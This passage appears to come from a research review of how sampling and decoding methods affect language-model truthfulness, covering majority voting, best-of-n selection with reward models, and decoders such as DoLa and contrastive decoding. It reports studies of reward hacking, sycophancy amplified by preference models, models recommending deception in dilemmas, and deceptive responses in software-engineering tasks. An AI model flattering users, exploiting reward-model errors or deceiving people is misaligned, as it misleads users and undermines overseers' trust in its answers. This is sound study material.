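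However, majority voting hides how divided the samples were. A user who asks a single-sample system the same question twice has a 48% chance of seeing it contradict itself, which is a useful warning. When 41 votes decide each reply, the chance falls to about 17%, and with 101 votes to about 4%, though the model is as divided as before. Stating the winning answer without qualification therefore suggests more certainty than the samples support, and adding votes strengthens that impression.

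The system has already counted the votes, so it could accurately report that 25 of 41 attempts gave one answer and 16 gave another. Presenting this as a 61% chance that the majority answer is right would be a different claim, and Ding's results show that it can be badly wrong.

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model can describe such a split in words, for example by replying that a city is probably Paris but could be Toulouse or Marseille. To score a summary, the researchers hid one word in a newly sampled answer and had a second model predict it, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 samples. A good summary leads to nearly the same predictions as the samples. Even reasoning models described their own range of answers poorly when asked directly, but the descriptions were faithful when several samples were drawn first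 and the model was asked to summarise them.

Voting over final answers does not check the reasoning shown with the winning answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but supported this with inaccurate population figures. Samples that reach the same answer for incompatible reasons still count as agreeing, so a high vote share is no evidence that the explanation is right or that the other samples relied on it.

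## Choosing the best of many samples with a reward model

In best-of-n selection, the system draws n responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike majority voting, which gives every sample the same weight and needs answers that a program can match and count, this method works on any kind of text. *Inside-Out* used a probe as the scorer, but the usual choice is a reward model, also called a preference model, which developers train to predict which response people or other judges would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, describes best-of-n as simple and compatible with almost any model, but warns that it can worsen the effects of a flawed reward model. One flaw that matters especially for honesty is that a reward model can learn to score a false answer above a true one, because people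 sometimes prefer the false one.

### How far selection moves the output

Let u be a response's rank by score among the model's samples, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. This density is highest at u = 1, where it equals n, so selection can make a response at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

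The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become and averages this over the selected responses:

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact if scores never tie and no single response is very likely. Otherwise the distance is smaller. With natural logarithms, it is at most 1.8 for 16 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 7.3 for 4,096, so it grows much more slowly than the number of samples.

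One kind of response can become much more common even when the overall distance is modest. Suppose 2% of a model's samples are persuasive falsehoods, and the reward model scores these above everything else. The system then returns a falsehood whenever there is at least one among the n samples, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for a single sample, 28% for 16 and 73% for 64.

Best-of-n sampling can also return the language model's least likely answer. In the worked example about the author of a book, B with the second surname has a probability of 0.03. If the reward model scores that answer highest, a best-of-64 system returns it 86% of the time. A majority vote over the same 64 samples would almost never return it.

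Drawing more samples does no harm if the reward model is perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Harm comes from errors at the top of the ranking, which ordinary accuracy figures barely measure. If 2% of responses were persuasive falsehoods and a reward model misjudged only those, it would look 98% accurate on a random sample.

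### Preference models and users' mistaken beliefs

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used best-of-n sampling to measure how much the preference model from Claude 2's training encouraged it. Anthropic had trained that preference model partly on human judgements of helpfulness.

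They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, according to the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. They then prompted a version of Claude 1.3 to answer sycophantically and drew 4,096 responses to each misconception. Three scorers chose among the responses: the Claude 2 preference model, the same model with a request for truthful answers placed before the conversation, and an oracle that always preferred a truthful response.

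On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses chosen by the Claude 2 preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the oracle. The oracle can fail only when none of the 4,096 samples is truthful, so this was the case for roughly a quarter of these misconceptions. For roughly another half, the preference model chose a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

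Selection still made the responses more truthful than the sycophantic model's unselected ones, averaged over all the misconceptions, and the version prompted for truthfulness helped somewhat more. The sampled model had been told to flatter, so the 75% measures how poorly the preference model selects among such a model's responses, not how often Claude 2 misled its users. Claude 2 also judged which responses were truthful, and the hardest misconceptions are by definition the ones it found most plausible. Its grading is therefore least reliable on those misconceptions, which also gave the most striking result.

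Sharma and colleagues also drew up to 32 samples from a model that had no instruction to flatter. Selecting among them with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two kinds of sycophancy: shifting an answer towards the user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The version of the preference model prompted for truthfulness consistently gave less sycophantic results, so the ordinary version was passing over some more truthful answers even where it reduced sycophancy.

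Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how selection can do both. Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's error and 0 for any other response. Best-of-n changes the rate of agreement by exactly

n × Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹)

where the covariance is over ordinary samples from the model. As n grows, uⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero everywhere except near the top of the ranking. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing responses are overrepresented among the highest scores, and falls if correcting ones are.

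Their experiment is the most direct recent test of truthfulness under best-of-n. They took factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a user who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

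They then ran best-of-n on an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The average over all prompts could therefore improve even though selection made the answers worse for about a third of them.

The bias towards agreement could arise even if raters don't simply like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preference data. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and they were often largest where the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could learn to favour agreement from cases where the user was right, then also favour it where the user is wrong.

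One remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the score. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and penalised them. Shapira and colleagues say this reduces sycophancy under best-of-n, but warn that any detector of agreement is noisy and that optimising against it risks exploiting its mistakes. With a large n, best-of-n would tend to select flattery that the detector misses.

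### Why quality can rise and then fall

As with wide beams, the top-scoring sample in a large batch often scores highest partly because of noise. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality "reward overoptimization" or "reward hacking".

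An extension of the 2% example shows the pattern. Suppose that responses in the lower half of the ranking are right 40% of the time, those in the next 48% are right 80% of the time, and the top 2% are always false. The winner comes from the lower half with probability 0.5ⁿ and from the middle group with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, so the system's accuracy is

0.4 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ)

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
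|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 67% | 71% | 58% | 22% |

The reward model is reliable in the lower half of the ranking, and the first few samples move the choice out of that half. After that, more samples mostly increase the chance of including a falsehood, and by 16 samples the benefit is gone.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that expected quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If quality rises along the ranking up to some point and then falls, as it does here, it can cross any given level at most twice. Increasing n shifts the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ towards the top of the ranking, and averages taken with these weights cannot cross a level more often than quality itself does. Expected quality therefore also crosses each level at most twice, so it can have at most one peak. By the same reasoning, quality that falls first and then rises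 gives a single trough.

They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If the top 0.1% of the ranking in the example were all correct answers, accuracy would reach 72% at four samples, fall to 18% at 150 and climb back to 63% at 1,000. The result holds when quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. This condition is plausible for many reward models, but anyone relying on the result has to check that it holds.

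*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the same process as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, a wrong answer can win at large n even when right answers score higher on average. The paper derives a rule for when to stop sampling that uses only the scores, not labels. It leaves open the case where wrong answers score higher on average, which Shapira and colleagues found on 30% to 40% of their prompts.

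Average quality can also improve while the number of bad answers grows. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), which used 1,000 prompts based on film reviews, average quality improved as n rose from 1 to 32, but the number of unacceptable responses that the system rated as good rose from 104 to 210. The experiment did not measure truthfulness, but a system that became more helpful on average and more often confidently wrong would show the same pattern.

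### Tuning the number of samples and softening the choice

If quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs a set of responses with both reward-model scores and true quality ratings. If q(u) is the true quality at position u, it solves

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n, which finds the point where one more sample stops helping. In the example above, the solution is 4.2, so the developer would use four samples.

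Soft best-of-n keeps a large batch but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring response. It returns response i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. When λ is zero, the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose a batch of 64 contains one persuasive but false response with a score of 3, 32 responses with a score of 2 that are right 80% of the time, and 31 with a score of 0 that are right 40% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n always returns the false response. With λ = 1, soft best-of-n returns it 7% of the time and is right 70% of the time overall.

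In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Once n reached about 50, a well-chosen λ gave 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as true quality, and found that tuning either n or λ avoided the decline. When a small model's scores always conflicted with the larger one's, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the small model's scores.

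Both methods need a source of true ratings. They also find one setting for a whole set of prompts, although the right setting can differ between prompts. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that a single sample would give the most truthful answer on some prompts, while a large n would help on others.

### Coverage and the growth of error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze the benefits and risks of selection more generally. Let ε² be the average squared difference between a reward model's scores and true quality on samples drawn without selection. Choosing the best of n samples makes no response more than n times as likely, so the average squared error on the selected responses can be as high as nε², and the typical error as high as ε√n.

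The gain from a larger n depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the model already gives to good responses. Take some ideal system as the standard, and let C be the ratio between the probability it gives a response and the probability the original model gives it, averaged over the ideal system's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most about

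C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good response, and the second grows as the batch reaches responses that the reward model scores wrongly. If the reward model in the 2% example is off by 1 on the falsehoods and nearly exact elsewhere, ε² is 0.02. The second term is then 0.14 for one sample and 0.57 for 16. For 64 samples it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

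This is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n gets worse at about that rate. They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than ε√C, and that best-of-n cannot always reach that limit, even with the best choice of n. This is because n sets both how widely the system searches and how much it relies on the scores.

Their alternative accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and rejects everything below the threshold. A separate setting, β, caps the factor by which any response can become more likely at roughly the highest possible score divided by β. Drawing more samples then brings the output closer to a fixed target distribution without raising the cap. The method can still lose some accuracy as n grows, but not below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K, its accuracy held up with more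 samples, while that of best-of-n declined.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that the case against best-of-n "may be overstated" because developers often care about win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's response beats another's. But win rate is a poor guide to honesty because it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous falsehood equally as losses.

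### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it discourages all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead lower the score of a response when it appears unlike the data the reward model was trained on.

To measure familiarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary responses. The network predicts well for text like its training data and badly for other text, so its error serves as a warning. The corrected score is

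r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, T is the reward model's internal state, P is the network's prediction of it, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The system returns the response with the highest corrected score.

They tested this with Llama 3.2 3B and up to 512 samples per question, and trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K questions. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

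| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, it worked best to ignore the reward model's score and return the most familiar response. Choosing by the score lowered accuracy on both, most clearly on BigBench-Hard, where it fell to 1.7%.

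Part of the improvement may reflect a preference for the expected format, which would matter less in ordinary conversation. In one example, the reward model scored 1,000 responses to a question about loads of laundry. The highest-scoring response was long and orderly, but it confused two of the people, reached the wrong total and left out the required final line. The penalty moved it from first place to 996th. In another example, a short, correct response in the required format rose from 976th place to first.

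The penalty keeps the output close to what the model normally says, which makes an unusual but persuasive falsehood less likely to be chosen. But it may also count against a true answer that the model rarely gives, and it offers no protection when the model's usual answer is false.

### Testing reward models where selection will use them

Recent tests on questions with checkable answers show that reward models can be unreliable selectors. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports best-of-32 results for 14 scorers, one of which scored responses only by length, on five benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, choosing the highest-scoring response was less accurate than always choosing the same sample number, such as the seventh response to every question. This baseline puts the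 scorers at a slight disadvantage because the researchers picked the best sample number in hindsight, which probably makes it a few points more accurate than a random sample. Even so, a scorer that cannot beat it adds very little for the computation needed to generate 32 responses.

Developers could try to correct a reward model by labelling more examples, but labels on ordinary outputs can miss the errors that matter. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with trivia questions on which the user has stated a wrong belief. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it gave the user's 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated that training the model to score well with a judge that rewards agreement would raise this error rate to 37.7%. Best-of-n would reach the same rate at about 15 samples if every question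 carried the same 3.1% risk and the judge always scored the wrong answer higher.

The researchers first corrected the judge with 256 labelled answers drawn from the original model. The error rate stayed above 33% because 97% of those answers were correct and gave no information about the judge's fault. The researchers then drew the same number of labelled answers from a distribution that gives more weight to outputs the judge would promote. About half of these were wrong, and correcting the judge with them reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

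A similar problem arose with clinical notes, where the judge rewarded completeness and so favoured notes with invented vital signs. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after correction with ordinary notes and further training, but was 1.0% after correction with notes drawn from the other distribution. A language model, not a physician, flagged the inventions.

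These experiments changed the model through training, but best-of-n also favors rare outputs that the reward model overrates. A developer who plans to pick the best of 64 samples would learn more from checking a few hundred responses chosen this way than from checking the same number of ordinary responses.

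## Decoding methods designed to make answers truthful

Best-of-n chooses among finished responses, whereas other methods change how the model picks each token, on the assumption that it computes the right answer internally but ordinary decoding fails to output it. Researchers published three influential methods of this kind in 2022 and 2023 and reported gains in truthfulness. The models they used are weak by today's standards, and later tests on stronger models have mostly shown no such gains.

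Most of the evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A judge, usually another language model, marks whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a method can raise the truthfulness score just by making the model refuse more often. The main measure is therefore either the share of answers judged both truthful and informative or the product of the two separate percentages.

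### Subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, reasoned that small models make the same mistakes as large ones, only more often, so a token that the large model favours much more than the small one does is probably a good choice. Each candidate token x scores

log P_strong(x) − log P_weak(x)

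provided that the strong model gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability. In one example, the large model was inclined to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction put "1961" first. Without the cut-off, the winner would have been "NetMessage", a nonsensical token with a probability of three in a billion under the large model and far less under the small one.

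Contrastive decoding was designed to produce fluent, coherent text. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a softer version on the original LLaMA models and found that it helped with reasoning but not with recalling facts. With the 65-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.8% on GSM8K's math problems but fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA.

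### Subtracting earlier layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, replaced the weak model with an earlier stage of the same model. A language model normally turns only its last layer's internal state into token probabilities, but the same calculation works on the state of any layer. At each step, DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) finds the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones and scores tokens by

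log P_final(x) − log P_early(x)

with the same cut-off as before. The idea is that early layers capture what sounds plausible and later layers add facts. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may find "Seattle" likely at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes likely only near the end. Suppose Seattle has a probability of 0.5 in both layers and Olympia rises from 0.05 to 0.4. Ordinary greedy decoding returns Seattle. Under DoLa, Seattle's ratio is 1 and Olympia's is 8, so after rescaling Olympia gets 0.89. Among the tokens that pass the cut-off, only the growth in probability counts, so a token at 0.06 could beat one at 0.5.

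The next table gives Chuang and colleagues' TruthfulQA results for LLaMA models not trained to follow instructions. Each cell shows the percentage under ordinary decoding, then under the method.

| Method and model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| DoLa, 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| Contrastive decoding, 33B | 62.5 → 81.5 | 69.0 → 45.0 | 31.7 → 36.7 |
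| DoLa, 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| Contrastive decoding, 65B | 50.2 → 75.0 | 84.5 → 57.9 | 34.8 → 43.4 |

DoLa's largest combined gain, on the 33B model, came with a drop in truthfulness. The model had been replying "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions, and DoLa cut this to 8%. Contrastive decoding raised refusals to 63%, but it may have been at a disadvantage here because its weak model was LLaMA 7B. O'Brien and Lewis found that subtracting a 7B model hurt reasoning, while subtracting a 1.5B model helped.

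Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) independently retested DoLa on ten models in *Steering off Course*. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, they found clear gains only for the first LLaMA and for Pythia, another early model. They also found an error in the original multiple-choice scoring. Chuang and colleagues had added up the contrast scores over each answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour or penalise long answers. With the error fixed, DoLa raised the probability that LLaMA 7B placed on true answers from 0.41 to 0.52, rather than to 0.64. The error should not affect the free-text results in the table, because correcting it never changes which token ranks first.

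Da Silva and colleagues also examined the premise. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. If Seattle and Olympia become likely at the same layer, an early layer offers little to tell them apart.

### Shifting internal states

The third method changes the model's internal states while it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, began with probes on LLaMA 7B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They trained one probe per head to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. The best was right 83% of the time, some 40 points above the model's own accuracy when it wrote answers. They then took the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, added to each head's output x a fixed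 shift:

x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α, typically 15, sets the strength.

On Alpaca, the instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B, the combined score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts produced more "I have no comment" replies, and past a certain strength the combined score fell. On the original LLaMA 7B, the simpler method of putting some TruthfulQA questions with correct answers into the prompt raised the score from 30.5% to 49.5%. An intervention based on the same share of the questions raised it to 43.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%.

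The method depends on "truth" having roughly the same direction across subjects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that such directions do not carry over to harder tasks and depend on the instructions in the prompt. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), shifting Llama 8B along a general truth direction made it slightly worse at telling true from false. Directions specific to one subject mostly helped, but they seemed to strengthen right answers that the model already favoured instead of correcting wrong ones. That would limit their use for the recall failures in *Inside-Out*, where the model favours a wrong answer.

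Intervention also makes honesty harder to measure. Pushing an attention head's output along the direction a probe measures raises the probe's score whether or not the answer improves, so that probe is no longer an independent check on what the model says.

### A controlled comparison

Most of these gains came from models that started with combined scores of about 25% to 35%. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked whether anything remains when the starting point is above 60%. The study covers 15 methods, five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three benchmarks, though not every combination of them. It applies six controls:

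- training any learned method on data from outside the test
- using more than one judge
- comparing against simple changes of temperature and top-p
- checking whether changes in length or refusals explain a gain
- reporting confidence intervals
- repeating runs with different random seeds

The main comparison uses Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA. The figures below are the percentage of answers that Llama 3.3 70B judged both truthful and informative. The learned adapter is a small network trained to adjust the model's token scores.

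| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best of four | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| Learned adapter | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| Reasoning before answering | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
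| Self-critique, then a revised answer | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |

No method that works on individual tokens clearly beat greedy decoding. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 also made little difference on this benchmark or the study's other two. The tests were too small to rule out an effect, though. For the adapter on 200 questions, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10, and a test on 100 questions is even less precise. Sun also had to reimplement DoLa because the official code doesn't support Llama 3, and differences between the two versions could explain some of the lost gain.

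Contrastive decoding again made the model more cautious, raising truthfulness from 66% to 93% but lowering informativeness from 69% to 61%. When Sun increased the weight of the subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0, informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% with no trend. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. The combined score at the weakest setting is above greedy decoding's, but it comes from only 50 questions.

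A refusal is honest if the model doesn't favour any answer. If it does favour one, "I have no comment" hides that answer, yet a truthfulness score gives the refusal the same credit as an honest admission of ignorance.

Having the model reason before answering raised scores far more than any method that adjusts individual tokens. A version limited to 64 tokens scored 75% with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding, so length alone can't explain the improvement. A prompt that cast the model as a fact-checker reached 80.2% on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, but it told the model to examine common beliefs, which is what the benchmark tests. The benefit of reasoning also varied by model. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by about 16 points on TriviaQA but didn't improve its score on TruthfulQA.

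Sun suggests that instruction tuning has already achieved much of what adjusting token probabilities can, and that the remaining errors respond better to reasoning. The experiments do not test this explanation, but it would fit the evidence from *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning makes new answers reachable. DoLa and contrastive decoding, by contrast, only reorder tokens that already have a fair probability.

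### How much depends on the judge

The table's self-critique result reverses under a different judge. Sun kept all 817 pairs of first and revised answers and had two more models score them. The last two columns split the change by whether the revision was longer or shorter than the first answer.

| Judge | First answer | Revised answer | Change | Longer revisions | Shorter revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
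| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero for both the gain under Llama (0.5 to 5.6 points) and the loss under GPT-6 Astra (1.5 to 6.5 points). Nearly all the disagreement between the two judges was over revisions longer than the first answer. The experiment allowed 128 tokens for a first answer and 256 for a revision. Of the first answers, 595 stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 revisions. Llama may have scored complete answers higher, while Astra may have found more false statements in longer ones, since one false claim makes an answer untruthful. No human graded the answers, so it is unclear which judge was right.

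The larger problem, shown in the first column, is that the score depends more on the judge than on most of the methods. The same greedy answers score 61.1% with one judge and 39.4% with another, a gap of nearly 22 points, while most of the methods moved the score by 3 points or less. Rewording the judge's instructions moved the score of another set of identical answers between 76% and 83%. Even asking the same judge again turned the adapter's 2-point loss into a 1-point gain. The 12-point gain from reasoning before answering has not been checked this way, because Sun could not recover the texts of those answers. It rests on one judge from the same model family as the model it graded.

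Sun's seven-point checklist for future studies is based on these results. It asks researchers to:

1. report any overlap between training and test questions
2. use judges from several model families and give truthfulness and informativeness separately
3. try at least two wordings of the judge's instructions on the same answers
4. compare with temperature and top-p settings on the same questions, with the same length limits
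5. analyse length, refusals and remarks such as "here is the revised answer" separately
6. give confidence intervals for paired differences
7. repeat the evaluation at least three times where possible

Methods that train a model to be factual have similar problems. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of them and tested them on one base model. None was significantly better overall than the base model without the training, and switching the judge or the source of evidence changed the scores more than any method did.

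### Recent positive results

Newer decoders do report gains on instruction-tuned models. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, penalise text that makes the model's middle layers unstable. When several tokens are close in probability, their decoder, CoCoA, extends each into a short span S. It then measures how much the span's internal representation changes from one middle layer to the next, averages this into a disagreement score D, and picks the span with the highest value of

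log P(S) × (1 + αD(S))

Since log P is negative, more disagreement lowers the score. With α = 1, a span with a probability of 0.40 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores −1.19, so it ranks below a span with a probability of 0.35 and a disagreement of 0.1, which scores −1.15.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score on TruthfulQA rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. Setting the penalty to zero still gave 42.2%, so about a third of the gain came from comparing spans instead of single tokens. Truthfulness rose by 14 points, 10 of them without the penalty, and refusals increased from 13.5% to 22%. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also scored the answers excluding refusals, as the checklist requires, and the gain remained. But the same version of the decoder gained only 3.5 points on Mistral 7B and scored slightly below greedy decoding on all three Qwen2.5 models.

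Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, report more consistent improvements. Their method extends the idea behind majority voting to free text. It first samples several responses r₁ to rₖ to a prompt q. For each one, it builds a new input containing the prompt, that response and a request to answer again. The model processes all the inputs in parallel, and at each step the method adds the token x with the highest total

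Σⱼ log P(x | q, rⱼ, q, text so far)

to every copy. A token that any copy finds very unlikely does badly. If three copies give one token probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 and another token 0.3 each, the second wins, although two of the three copies prefer the first.

The combined score on TruthfulQA rose for all six model families, by between 3.7 points (Mistral) and 11.2 points (Llama 3). Informativeness stayed at 99% or above, so the gains did not come from refusals. DoLa changed the same models' scores by between −1.6 and +1.2 points, which supports Sun's result, obtained with a different judge. In longer text, where Llama 3 listed the achievements of computer scientists, the share of correct statements also rose, from 26.6% to 42.0%.

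*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a different way of choosing layers scores as well as DoLa or better, but leaves free-form answers to future work. On models whose scores DoLa does not improve, matching DoLa is little evidence that the new method helps.

None of these studies includes the full set of controls. CoCoA's scores on TruthfulQA come from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Integrative Decoding's come from GPT-4. Neither comparison includes a range of temperatures or a model that simply reasons before answering, and the main results have no confidence intervals. CoCoA's result for Llama also uses the penalty strength that scored best on TruthfulQA itself. Greedy decoding of Llama 3 models scores 37.8%, 51.6% and 61.1% in the three studies, so comparing scores across papers is not a reliable way to rank the methods.

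The evidence for Integrative Decoding is stronger, because on TruthfulQA it also beat five other repeated-sampling methods for most of the models. It is still unclear how much of its gain comes from combining the samples. Some may come from rewriting, since each copy of the model sees an earlier answer and writes a new one. In Sun's study, asking Llama 3 8B to rewrite its answer without any critique raised its score by 12.5 points on 200 questions. But Cheng and colleagues found that Integrative Decoding's gain grew with the number of samples, so rewriting is unlikely to explain all of it.

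## Dilemmas in which honesty has a cost

Tests such as TruthfulQA measure whether a model gets facts right. But a model can have every relevant fact and still recommend a lie, and the decoding policy might change how often it does. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied this with dilemmas in which telling the truth would make someone lose money or standing. Models chose honesty more often after reasoning, and when answers were resampled, deceptive choices changed far more often than honest ones. The first result is good evidence that the decoding policy matters. The second follows because most answers were honest to begin with.

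### Two ways to read a choice

The researchers wrote one set of dilemmas, DoubleBind, and adapted another, DailyDilemmas. In one dilemma from DoubleBind, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. In one from DailyDilemmas, a player can report a bug in an online game or use it to win a match, and the prize money varies. The options appear as A and B in random order, and people decided which one counted as honest.

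Yuan and colleagues obtained the model's choice in two ways. In the first, which they call token-forcing, they read the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately after the dilemma. In the second, they had the model reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length, before they read the same two probabilities. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

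The models only recommended an option and did not deceive anyone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these recommendations do not capture what a model would do under stress. "Honest" also has a different meaning here, because it describes the conduct a model recommends. A model that favours accepting the praise, and says so, is honestly reporting its own ranking.

The labels can be debatable too. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma 3 27B recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child from the parents' anger. The option labeled honest was to say that the child ate it, which the model described as partly dishonest because it shifts the blame.

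Tests of what models do can give different results. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measured deceptive responses by seven models in software engineering tasks and found overall rates of 50% and 64% on its two types of task. GPT-5.5's rate was 2.5% on one type and 44.2% on the other, while Claude Opus 4.8's rates were 3.3% and zero. The benchmark used temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it, so these figures do not measure the effect of random sampling.

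### What reasoning changed

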